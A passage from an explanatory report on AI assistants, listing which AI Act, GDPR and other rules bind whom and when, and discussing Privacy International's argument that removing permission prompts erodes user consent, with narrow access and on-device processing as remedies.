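| AI Act: mark AI-generated text for detection by software | Providers | Since 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| AI Act: human oversight | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | From 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
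| GDPR | Providers and employers, but not purely private users | Since May 2018 |
| Singapore's framework | Nobody | Voluntary |
| UK Information Commissioner's report | Nobody, though UK data protection law does bind organisations | Published January 2026 |
| NIST's work on standards | Nobody | Voluntary |

The European Commission's two sets of guidelines don't bind anyone either. They explain how the Commission reads the AI Act, but only the Court of Justice can interpret it authoritatively.

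### Low friction and consent

Even an assistant that complies with all these rules may leave its user with little real choice. Privacy International objects to developers' aim of making assistants work with as little friction as possible. It argues that this friction is the user's consent, involvement and knowledge of what the assistant needs for a task. A developer who removes it also removes the user's chances to refuse, as happened with Robb's "always allow". Developers are more tempted to do this when their company also makes the operating system, because no other company can then insist on permission screens.

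Narrow permissions can reduce the conflict. Privacy International itself calls for replacing "accept all" with minimal, momentary access, keeping detailed records of what the assistant does, and requiring approval before potentially damaging actions. For the meeting request, the assistant might get access to one calendar and one note, and lose it when the task ends. This need not bring back constant prompts, since people in the ConLeash study gave lasting permission more readily when they could limit it to particular files and recipients.

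Processing on the device also helps. A small model on the phone could find the two project meetings and send only the chosen one to a larger model elsewhere. Some tasks still need more computing power than a phone has, and local processing doesn't stop an assistant from emailing the wrong people. The user also can't consent on the attendees' behalf, but sending one calendar entry to a remote server exposes much less of their correspondence than sending the whole inbox.
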